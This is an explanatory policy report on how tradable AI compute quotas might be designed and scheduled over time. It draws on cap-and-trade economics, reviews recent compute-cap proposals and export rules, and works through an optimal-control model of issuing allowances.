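# How tradable AI compute quotas should be set over time: what optimal-control results on cap-and-trade imply

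## What are tradable allowances, and what would a compute quota limit?

Under cap and trade, a government limits the total amount of something that firms emit or use, but lets the firms settle among themselves who uses how much. The regulator sets a cap on the total for a period and issues allowances (permits) that add up to it. Each allowance is a right to emit or use one unit, and firms may buy and sell them. Cap and trade developed as a way to control air pollution. The United States has used it against acid rain since 1995, and 41 greenhouse-gas systems now cover 26% of the world's emissions, according to *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026), a status report from the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP). Several people have proposed similar limits on the computing power used to develop artificial intelligence. A compute quota here means an allowance measured in computing work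 instead of tonnes of gas.

### How an allowance market works

Under the European Union's emissions trading directive (2024), one allowance permits its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent during a specified period. A factory that emits 10,000 tonnes in a year therefore owes 10,000 allowances. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* (emissions trading system), the factory must file an emissions report, checked by an accredited independent verifier, by 31 March of the following year. By 30 September, it must surrender its allowances, which uses them up. A firm that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and the authorities publish its name.

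The firm also still owes the missing allowances, as Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency tells operators. If paying the fine settled the debt, no firm would pay much more than €100 for an allowance, and once the price reached that level, firms could emit as much as they liked. Because they still owe the allowances, total emissions stay within the cap over time, though not necessarily every year. The American acid rain programme has the same rule. A power plant that is short of allowances gives up an equal number of future allowances and also pays a penalty per ton, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?*

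Regulators distribute allowances in two main ways. In an auction, firms bid for them and the government keeps the revenue. Under free allocation, each firm's share is based on either its past emissions or a benchmark for its industry. The EU auctions most of its allowances. It reserves free ones chiefly for industries that might otherwise move production outside the cap, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024).

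The rules must also set whether firms can move allowances between years. Banking means saving an unused allowance for a later year, and borrowing means using a future year's allowance now. Both let firms even out their costs over time, but borrowing can leave too few allowances for later years, and most programmes allow only banking, according to *Cap and Trade Basics*, a guide from C2ES, an American climate policy institute.

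### Why trade reaches the cap at least cost

A given cut costs some firms more than others, which is a problem if a regulator gives every firm the same limit and doesn't let them trade. PMR and ICAP's *Emissions Trading in Practice* (2021), a handbook for governments, illustrates this with two imaginary companies, High-Cost Corp. and Low-Cost Inc. Each emits 100 units under business as usual, meaning with no regulation. The government wants to limit their combined emissions to 100 units, so together they must find 100 units of abatement, which is anything a firm does to need fewer allowances.

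The handbook's cost curves have no numbers, so the dollar figures here are illustrative assumptions that reproduce its outcome. In this example, each company's marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more unit, rises in a straight line as it cuts more. It is $7 times the units already cut for High-Cost and $3 times for Low-Cost. Under equal limits of 50, the last unit cut costs High-Cost $350 and Low-Cost $150. High-Cost would therefore buy another allowance for anything below $350, and Low-Cost would sell one for anything above $150 and make the extra cut itself. That trade leaves total emissions at 100 and lowers the combined cost by the difference between the two marginal costs. Further trades save money until the marginal costs are equal. If High-Cost cuts *a* units and Low-Cost cuts 100 − *a*, they are equal when 7*a* = 3(100 − *a*), so *a* = 30 and the price of an allowance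 is $210.

| | Equal limits, no trade | After trade |
|---|---|---|
| High-Cost emissions | 50 | 70 |
| Low-Cost emissions | 50 | 30 |
| High-Cost marginal cost | $350 | $210 |
| Low-Cost marginal cost | $150 | $210 |
| High-Cost total abatement cost | $8,750 | $3,150 |
| Low-Cost total abatement cost | $3,750 | $7,350 |
| Combined abatement cost | $12,500 | $10,500 |

High-Cost buys 20 allowances for $4,200. After this payment, High-Cost is $1,400 better off than under equal limits, and Low-Cost is $600 better off. The same argument applies to any number of firms whose marginal costs rise as they cut. If two firms' marginal costs differ, some trade between them saves money, so meeting the cap costs least when all marginal costs are equal. A single market price achieves this without the regulator needing to know any firm's costs.

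The starting allocation changes who pays, but not how much each firm emits. Had Low-Cost received all 100 allowances, High-Cost would have bought 70 of them at $210 and still emitted 70. Schmalensee and Stavins (2017), in *The design of environmental markets*, state this as a general result that holds unless trading is costly in particular ways. In their review of the American sulphur dioxide market, estimates put the programme's costs at least 15% and perhaps as much as 90% below those of various alternative policies, although the earlier deregulation of railroad rates accounts for part of the savings.

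The example tacitly assumes that each company takes the price as given. With only two traders, each would notice that its own purchases moved the price, and might buy less to push it down. EPA's *What Is Emissions Trading?* lists consistent and accurate measurement and a significant number of emissions sources among the conditions under which trading works best. A market in compute for the most advanced AI would have only a handful of large buyers.

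### Flow and stock pollutants

When allowances should become available depends on how the harm arises. A flow pollutant does its damage quickly and then disperses, so the harm depends on the current rate of emission; O'Reilly's *The Sustainability Standard*, a textbook chapter, gives smog and noise as examples. A stock pollutant accumulates, and the harm depends on how much has built up. Carbon dioxide and the pesticide DDT are of this kind. Withagen and Toman (1998), in *Accumulative Pollution, "Clean Technology," and Policy Design*, write the build-up as

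d*x*/d*t* = *y* − *A*(*x*),

where *x* is the stock, *y* is the current rate of emission and *A*(*x*) is the amount that the environment breaks down or absorbs per unit of time.

A regulator could allow 100 units of emissions over two years as 50 and 50, or as 90 and 10. If the pollutant is a flow and yearly harm equals the square of yearly emissions, the even schedule causes 5,000 units of harm and the uneven one 8,200. If the pollutant is a stock that never decays, and harm depends only on the total at the end, both schedules cause equal harm and the regulator can choose whichever is cheaper for firms. With real stock pollutants, timing usually does affect harm, because an early tonne has longer to do damage and some of it decays along the way.

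### What a compute quota would count

Compute is short for computing power. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. A GPU-hour is one hour of running one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does much of the computing in AI.

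Converting between FLOP and GPU-hours requires knowing the chip's speed. A hypothetical chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A job of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or just under twelve days on 10,000 chips. A chip twice as fast would need half the GPU-hours, so a fixed quota in GPU-hours would allow more computation whenever chips improved, while a fixed quota in FLOP would not.

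Developers use compute for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. One request takes far less compute than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that a popular model's inference can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A quota on training compute alone would leave inference uncapped.

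*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case that governments can control compute. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell, whereas people can copy and share data and algorithms, the other inputs to AI development, at almost no cost. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Computing work can also be counted. A very small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips, so a government has few companies to deal with. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them.

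### Why limit compute, and why not

The argument for a limit is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. If capabilities arrive faster than people learn to control them, slowing the growth of compute gives people more time to learn. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support a California bill because they want AI development to slow down so that researchers can do more work on safety. The feared hazards include biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of effective human control. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has cited all three in calling for federal safety legislation, though one can share these worries without wanting a cap on compute.

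Opponents object first that a limit would delay the benefits of capable models along with the risks. These models may speed up drug discovery and improve public services. Some also object that capping American developers would give China an advantage, though this depends on whether China would accept a similar limit. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, doubts the premise behind a limit. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told an interviewer in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Sacks also argues that compute rules burden small firms, because well-funded laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups can (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed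 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

### Thresholds and quotas

Sacks was objecting to a threshold, which is a different instrument from a quota. A threshold attaches duties to any model whose training used more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and then requires the developer to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The American proposal that Sacks criticised uses the same figure. According to EconoTimes, leading models are at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher.

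These rules don't limit total training compute. A developer could train ten models at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, 9 × 10²⁵ in all, without crossing the threshold. Another could train a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, carry out its duties and start again the next month. If a regulator instead issued allowances for 10²⁷ FLOP of training in a year, developers could together carry out one run at today's frontier, a hundred runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, or a mixture that stayed within the total. Each unit of compute would also carry a price, so every developer would have some reason to train a smaller model, do fewer runs or start later, which are the compute equivalents of abatement.

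The objection that regulation burdens small firms applies differently to tradable allowances, because their cost rises with compute use. Duties that apply above a threshold are largely a fixed cost, which is hardest on the firms with the least revenue. Small firms would still have to measure and report their compute under a quota, but a regulator could exempt those below a threshold, much as carbon markets exclude small emitters.

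A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so the regulator need not care who ends up with the allowances. Compute is different, because 10²⁷ FLOP in one training run may well produce something more dangerous than the same amount spread over a hundred runs. Trade sends allowances to the highest bidder, who could use them for a single enormous run. Sulphur dioxide trading raised a similar worry, that emissions would concentrate in local "hot spots", though Schmalensee and Stavins report that no significant ones appeared.

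It is also unclear whether compute behaves like a flow or a stock. Models and the know-how gained in building them persist after the chips are put to other uses, as a stock would, but the time people have to prepare for each new capability depends on how fast developers use compute now, which is a flow. Business-as-usual compute use is also growing at a rate that few pollutants have matched. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that the training compute of notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

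Economists have used optimal control, the mathematics of choosing the best path over time, to work out how a regulator should issue emission permits when firms can trade them and face shocks. Nobody appears to have published a full model of this kind for compute, so it is unclear whether the best path for permits would also be best for compute quotas.

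## Who has proposed compute quotas, and how would they work?

Two designs from early 2026 would let AI developers trade compute quotas. One would cap large training runs, and the other would cap only inference. Most of the more recent proposals would instead limit the share of its own compute that each company may spend on research, without allowing trading. The US government has also written country-by-country quotas for AI chips.

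### Tradable permits for large training runs

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes capping the total compute available in each period for "high-stakes training runs". A regulator would decide which runs count, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It would auction permits measured in units of compute, which developers could then trade.

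The permits are risk-weighted: independent evaluators assess a developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer owes. Christoph gives no values, so suppose the multiplier is 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one. For a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the careful developer would owe 3.2 × 10²⁶ permits and the careless one 6 × 10²⁶. The weighting would give developers a financial reason to invest in safety, which a plain compute cap doesn't.

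The multiplier also means that the regulator no longer controls total compute. With 10²⁷ permits, developers could use 10²⁷ FLOP if the average multiplier were 1, and twice as much if it fell to 0.5. That is reasonable if the multipliers track risk, but if developers merely learn to do well in evaluations, the cap loosens without a matching fall in risk. Timing is also a problem, because nobody can evaluate a model before it exists. A regulator could settle accounts after the run, as carbon markets do after each year's emissions, but by then the developer would already have the model.

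Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private innovation. Christoph replies that bank regulators, who make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, cope with similar problems of measurement and gaming, and that an imperfect price is better than none. This is only partly convincing, because bank regulators can check their risk weights against long records of defaults, and no such record exists for frontier models. Splitting looks easier to deal with, since a regulator could add up all of a company's runs, though it would then have to count the small ones too.

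Christoph doesn't say how large the cap should be or how it should change, but notes that EU regulators first issued too many carbon allowances and then had to tighten the cap after the price crashed.

### Cap and trade for inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) mainly want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete, rather than slow the development of dangerous models. They would cap the power that companies use for inference but leave training uncapped, because they fear that a cap on all development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". The cap would still cover a lot of computing, since they estimate that OpenAI alone uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer requests, about as much as it takes to train a leading model.

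The regulator would give allowances free to every company above a certain size, using the formula

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*.

Here *O* is the company's own inference in FLOP, and *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. *C* is an assistance factor, which is 1 unless the regulator wants to favour or penalise the company. If the company's chips actually need power *E* per FLOP, its allowances cover *F* = *A*/*E* operations. With *C* = 1, a company at the benchmark gets enough allowances for its current inference. A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark gets enough for 1.25 times its current inference, and can sell or bank the surplus.

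Despite its name, this scheme has no fixed cap. If every company doubled its inference, *O* would double and so would the allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it. But if *B* and *E* both halve, *B*/*E* stays the same, and companies can do as much computing as before with less power, which helps the environment.

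Measuring output in FLOP is also odd, because an AI company that learned to answer the same questions with half the computation would get half the allowances in later years. A steel plant's output is measured in tonnes of steel, so it keeps its allocation when it finds a cleaner process. Counting answers, or the amount of text produced, would similarly let an AI company keep its allowances when it became more efficient.

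The paper also describes an alternative, grandfathering, under which *A* = γ × *H*, where *H* is the company's historical use and γ is a factor below 1. With *H* fixed, this would be a real cap, and lowering γ each year would tighten it over time. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarks because they think grandfathering does less to encourage investment in efficient technology.

### What their theorem proves

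Bornstein and Bedi also offer a theorem that companies compute less under their system. They assume that a company using *x* FLOP makes errors that cost it 1/*x*ᵏ, where *k* is a positive number that sets how fast errors fall as the company computes more. Each FLOP costs *a* in electricity, cooling and so on. The company therefore maximises

*u*(*x*) = −*x*⁻ᵏ − *ax*.

It keeps adding FLOP until the gain from the last one, *k*/*x*ᵏ⁺¹, equals its cost *a*. That gives *x*\* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

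Now the company receives a quota of *F* and can buy or sell allowances at a price *b* per FLOP. Using a FLOP means either buying an allowance or giving up the chance to sell one, so each FLOP really costs *a* + *b*. The best choice becomes

*x*\* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, use falls from √100 = 10 to √50 = 7.07.

The quota *F* doesn't appear in this answer. A company with a quota of 1,000 would still use 7.07 and sell the other 993. If every company had such a quota, all would be selling and none buying, so the price would drop to zero and use would return to 10. Bornstein and Bedi take the price *b* as given, so their theorem proves that companies use less compute when it costs more, as they would under a tax, but not that a cap would create that price.

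A further calculation, which is not in their paper, fills the gap. Assume identical companies that take the price as given, with an average quota of *F* that doesn't depend on their use. Whenever allowances have a positive price, average use must equal *F*. Setting *x*\* = *F* and solving for the price gives *b* = *k*/*F*ᵏ⁺¹ − *a*. If the formula gives a negative number, the price is zero and the cap does nothing. For *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01:

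| Average quota *F* | Allowance price *b* | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 7.07 | 0.01 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 0.15 | 2.5 |

The price of 0.01 in the original example is therefore right only if the regulator sets the average quota at 7.07. Halving the quota from 5 to 2.5 makes the price five times higher.

The allocation formula also weakens the incentive to reduce use, which the theorem doesn't capture because it covers a single year and treats *F* as fixed. Under *A* = *O* × *B* × *C*, a company that uses more this year receives more allowances later. Suppose a company is at the benchmark, its allocation equals its use in the previous year, the price stays at 0.01, and the company values next year's dollar at 95 cents today. Using one more FLOP costs 0.01 in allowances now but brings allowances next year that are worth 0.0095 today. The net price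 is therefore 0.0005, and use falls from 10 to 9.76, rather than to 7.07 as it would if *F* were fixed.

The paper considers the objections that regulation harms growth and that national security requires unimpeded AI development. It cites an estimate that regulatory restrictions reduced economic growth by around 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. Its best counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched leading models at a fraction of the cost, even though American export controls denied it the best chips. This suggests that a limit on compute need not stop growth, but also that a quota might not do much to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. An inference-only cap could even speed up their arrival, because it makes serving customers more expensive while training still needs no allowances.

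### Limits on the share of compute used for research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants to move compute in the opposite direction, from research to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of each company's compute that goes to "capabilities R&D", which includes training more capable models, experimenting with algorithms and data, and running AI systems that help with either. Companies would disclose how they use their GPU-hours, and independent auditors would check these disclosures. In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%.

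Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. They think this is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". They published the plan quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

A quota set as a share of a company's total compute lets the company do more research as it buys more chips. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to the old level in about two years; if the total quadruples every year, it takes just over one. Research compute would stay at about 23% of what it would have been without the cut, but it would grow just as fast. To slow that growth, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share.

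The cap is also harder for some companies to meet than for others. Under a 15% limit, each extra GPU-hour of research requires 5.7 extra GPU-hours of non-research use. That is easy for a company with many paying customers but nearly impossible for one that only does research. Trading would even out this burden, but one developer could then buy up the others' research quotas.

An earlier plan from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would instead set minimum shares for how companies use their compute. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. They would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so they would gain little by hiding capabilities work in it. Auditors therefore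 wouldn't have to judge whether the research was really about safety. The government would measure the capabilities of leading models and adjust the minimum shares accordingly.

California's SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would cap AI research compute by law. According to Lifland and colleagues, it would apply from April 2027 to developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill leaves the cap's percentage blank. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the percentage every quarter. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model in their own research. In late November, elifland and romeo's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment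 lags* (2026) judged a cap about as good as such a delay or slightly better. It favoured using both, because the cap slows research immediately while the delay has more lasting benefits.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill but see ways around it. They point out that it exempts work with models trained on less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that better algorithms are making those models more useful for research. They recommend removing or revising this exemption. A large developer could also leave research to start-ups, or choose a counting method that makes its research share look small. Congress could block the bill too. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

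Leicht (2026) makes a more basic complaint in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knows what pacing AI would mean in practice and many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. Larsen and Dean have at least supplied a mechanism. They admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, but say the exact line doesn't matter as long as companies can't make large capability gains through permitted work. This answer is weak because an auditor would still have to predict which work leads to large gains.

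Others object that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both countries now devote 64% of their compute to research and only American companies cut that share to 15%, the American advantage in research compute falls to about two to one. The United States would still be ahead, but with much less room for error if export controls failed. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

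Cutting capability research may also be the wrong way to free up compute for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. When development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51%. Cutting capability research as well adds little, since the best such rule tested lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. But the model also requires the regulator to meet a deadline for every capability, which rules out a long slowdown from the start. Given that limit and the high remaining risk, the result is a weak argument against considering a long slowdown.

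Larsen and Dean see their year's delay as time to arrange a more durable measure, and they name two candidates. One is an international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of what leading models now use. This limit applies to each run, not to total compute. MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. They also accept that better methods could weaken it, which is one reason they would restrict some AI research as well.

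The other candidate is "AI 2040: Plan A", the AI Futures Project's scenario for an international slowdown. One of its creators told Lawfare that it goes year by year and is a recommendation, whereas the group's earlier "AI 2027" was a prediction. The scenario is deliberately optimistic about the choices governments make. In the scenario, governments coordinate internationally before they regulate seriously at home, but Lifland and colleagues now think the reverse order may be more realistic.

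### Chip quotas by country

The US government came closest to running a quota system in January 2025, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It was meant to let other countries benefit from AI while keeping the largest clusters of chips in places with little risk of theft or diversion. Zipp (2025), in *The Final Countdown*, counts 18 trusted countries that the rule exempted and around 150 that it capped.

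Each capped country had a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Governments that made satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice the default (Mondaq, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*). The Bureau counted licensed exports against each country's allocation, and countries couldn't trade their allocations.

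TPP measures capacity, so the rule limited the chips in a country, not the computing done on them. If the chips work with 16-bit numbers and run at 40% of their top speed, 790 million TPP comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. A country that filled its allocation could do that much computing every year without more quota.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a "three-year roadmap" meant to make things predictable for industry, but explains that the Bureau was not setting specific allocations for future years because security needs, world politics and the AI industry were all changing. Under the rule, approved companies would have separate allocations, so a country's total could exceed its quota.

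Zipp reports that a major chip company called the controls "misguided". The Bureau defended them by saying that foreign companies would still get large quantities of chips if they met security conditions, and that without worldwide licensing, Chinese companies would keep buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Neither view was tested, because in May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

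In January 2026, a narrower quota replaced a presumption against some exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company seeking to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau to certify that total shipments there are no more than half of its shipments of the same chip to American customers. The limit therefore changes automatically with American demand rather than with any measure of risk.

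### How the limits would change over time

| Proposal | What it limits | Tradable | Who gets the quota | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training | Yes | Buyers at auction | Left open |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for inference | Yes | Larger companies, free | Benchmark falls with efficiency, at no set rate |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute for capabilities research | No | Each company, in proportion to its compute | 15% from January 2027, as a stopgap |
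| SB 27 | Share of compute for frontier research | No | Each very large developer | Quarterly review; starting level blank |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips in each country | No | About 150 countries | Later allocations left open |
| January 2026 export rule | Certain chips sent to China and Macau | No | Licensed exporters | Half of American shipments |

None of these designs includes both a schedule of yearly limits and a reason for choosing it. Larsen and Dean propose a starting date and a figure of 15%, but no rule for when to change it to 10% or 20%. SB 27 gives that decision to officials, who would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

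Some writers would instead tie the limits to events. IFP, an American think tank, proposes moving resources away from automated AI research only after that research crosses set danger thresholds. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues for restrictions that change as AI advances, because a simple pause doesn't give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it. But waiting is risky if those levels are close. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project sees an even chance that AI will outperform human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after SB 27's cap would begin.

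## What does optimal control theory say about issuing allowances over time?

In the model that addresses this question most directly, the regulator should keep the allowance price constant. It would start each firm's account in debt and then issue enough allowances to cover business-as-usual emissions as they happened, including unexpected ones. It would therefore issue more allowances in a boom and fewer in a recession. Firms would abate at a steady rate, but total emissions would hit the target only on average.

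Each firm manages its allowance balance by cutting emissions and trading, while the regulator manages the whole market by issuing allowances. René Aïd and Sara Biagini solved this optimal-control problem in *Optimal dynamic regulation of carbon emissions market*, a 2021 preprint published in *Mathematical Finance* in 2023. They had in mind the European market, where the recession after the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions, firms had more allowances than they needed, and the price fell below €5 a tonne.

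Aïd and Biagini's model builds on Kollenberg and Taschini (2016), in which the regulator adjusts the allocation according to how many allowances firms have banked. Depending on the adjustment rate, that mechanism can act like a fixed quantity, a fixed price or something in between. Aïd and Biagini instead search a very wide class of dynamic allocations, including steady flows, sudden lumps and amounts that react to every shock.

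### Accounts, costs and penalties

The regulator oversees *N* firms for *T* years and checks compliance once, at the end. Without regulation, a firm's cumulative emissions by time *t* would be μ*t* + σ*W*(*t*), where μ is a known yearly trend and σ is the size of the shocks. *W* is a Brownian motion, a running total of small, unpredictable changes. Each firm's shocks are partly its own and partly common to all firms.

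Over a short time d*t*, the balance *X* of the firm's account changes by

d*X* = d*A* + (α + β − μ) d*t* − σ d*W*.

The firm receives d*A* allowances from the regulator, buys them from other firms at the rate β (negative if it sells) and abates at the rate α. Its trend emissions and shocks reduce the balance in its allowance account.

Abating at the rate α costs *h*α + α²/(2η) a year. The marginal cost is *h* + α/η, so it starts at *h* and rises linearly with α. A large η means firms can change their abatement cheaply. At the end, the firm pays a penalty of λ*X*(*T*)², whether it has too few allowances or too many. Real markets don't fine firms for spare allowances, but Aïd and Biagini use the square as a smoothed version of a real penalty. They say it can also represent the future damage from emissions that allowances don't cover.

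In this Stackelberg game, the regulator first announces how it will issue allowances, and each firm then minimises its own expected cost. To solve it, we work out how firms would respond to any allocation, then find the allocation with the cheapest response. Firms take the price as given and trade without friction, and there is no interest rate. To simplify the notation, the derivation below gives all firms the same trend and costs, though the original lets these differ.

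### How firms set the price

At time *t*, a firm can add a tonne to its final balance either by abating, which costs *h* + α/η, or by buying an allowance at the price *P*. The extra tonne changes the expected penalty by 2λEₜ[*X*(*T*)], where Eₜ means the expectation given everything known at time *t*. This is negative if the firm expects to end up short, so the tonne saves it money. The firm abates and buys until both costs equal the saving:

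*P*(*t*) = *h* + α(*t*)/η = −2λEₜ[*X*(*T*)].

Effort is therefore α = η(*P* − *h*). All firms face the same price, so they all expect the same final balance, and the price is −2λ times the expected average final balance.

This makes the price a martingale, meaning its expected change is always zero. The price is a fixed multiple of the best forecast of a single future number, and if people expected that forecast to rise next month, today's forecast would already be too low. Effort is linear in the price, so it is a martingale too. With an interest rate, the price of an allowance that firms can store would instead have to rise over time.

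The next step is to find what moves the price. Let *M*(*t*) be the number of allowances that an average firm expects to receive over the whole period, minus its trend emissions μ*T*. From here on, let *W*(*t*) be the average firm's accumulated shock, in tonnes. Purchases and sales cancel out across firms, so the expected average balance at the end is

*M*(*t*) + abatement so far + (*T* − *t*)α(*t*) − *W*(*t*).

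The third term uses the martingale property: the best forecast of effort at any later date is today's effort. If news now changes *M* by d*M* and *W* by d*W*, the price moves by d*P* and firms adjust their effort by η d*P* for the remaining *T* − *t* years. The price must therefore satisfy

d*P* = −2λ[d*M* − d*W* + η(*T* − *t*) d*P*].

Collecting the d*P* terms gives

d*P* = −*f*(*t*)(d*M* − d*W*), with *f*(*t*) = 2λ/(1 + 2λη(*T* − *t*)).

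News of extra allowances lowers the price, and an unexpected rise in emissions raises it. The price's sensitivity, *f*(*t*), grows as the deadline approaches, because firms have less time to spread out any extra abatement.

### Why the best price doesn't move

The regulator wants to cut expected emissions to a fraction ρ of business as usual, at the lowest expected total of abatement costs and final penalties. Expected effort never changes, so expected emissions per firm are *T*(μ − α(0)). Hitting the target requires α(0) = (1 − ρ)μ, which fixes the opening price:

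*P*(0) = *h* + (1 − ρ)μ/η.

Both the abatement cost and the final penalty depend on the square of the price. Substituting α = η(*P* − *h*) into the abatement cost gives (η/2)(*P*² − *h*²) a year, and the final penalty is *P*(*T*)²/(4λ). Because the price is a martingale, the expected value of *P*(*t*)² is *P*(0)² plus the variance of *P*(*t*). The target fixes *P*(0), so the regulator can affect only the variance, and expected cost is lowest when the variance is zero and the price is constant. The regulator doesn't aim for a constant price in itself. The constant price is optimal because marginal abatement cost rises, which makes alternating between heavy and light abatement more expensive than abating steadily.

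The price stays constant only if d*M* = d*W*. Whenever emissions are unexpectedly high by a tonne, the regulator must raise the total allocation by a tonne, and whenever they are unexpectedly low, it must take one away. One way to do this is to give each firm

*A*(*t*) = −*D* + μ*t* + σ*W*(*t*),

where *W* is once again the firm's own random process, and the opening debt is

*D* = (1 − ρ)μ*T* + *P*(0)/(2λ).

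The first part of the debt is the cut the regulator wants. The second is a small shortfall left at the end. Without this shortfall, there would be no penalty to give allowances a price.

Many other allocations do equally well, because only the average affects the price. The regulator could compensate the firms as a group and let them trade, or give some firms a smaller debt than others. This affects who pays, but not how much any firm abates. Aïd and Biagini (2025), in *Stochastic carbon regulation in continuous time*, see this freedom as useful because a regulator could use it to pursue another goal, such as financing new technology. But if a firm's trades move the price against it, the best policy is unique and must compensate each firm for its own shocks. They add that trading rates are then constant as well.

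The policy of covering business-as-usual emissions is hard to implement because the regulator has to distinguish shocks to those emissions from each firm's abatement. If it saw only actual emissions and topped up each account to match, a firm that abated a tonne would receive one allowance fewer and gain nothing. Splitting the top-up equally among six firms would be better, but each would still lose a sixth of the reward for abating. Regulators can measure actual emissions, but they have to estimate what a firm would have emitted without regulation, and the firm has a strong incentive to exaggerate that figure.

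### A five-year example

Workshop slides by Aïd, Arduca and colleagues (2024), *Optimal Dynamic Regulation of Carbon Emissions Market*, illustrate the policy with six sectors that together emit 2 billion tonnes a year. The regulator wants a 20% cut over five years. The other parameters are *h* = €25 a tonne, η = 6 × 10⁸ and λ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. The slides show most results as graphs, so the figures below are new calculations from the slides' parameters and formulas.

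Each sector emits about 333 million tonnes a year and must cut 66.7 million. The price is 25 + 66.7 million/(6 × 10⁸) = €25.11. The opening debt is 343 million tonnes per sector, or 2.06 billion in all, made up of the required cut of 2 billion and the final shortfall of 60 million. Abatement costs €50.1 billion over the five years and penalties add €0.8 billion, for a total of €50.9 billion.

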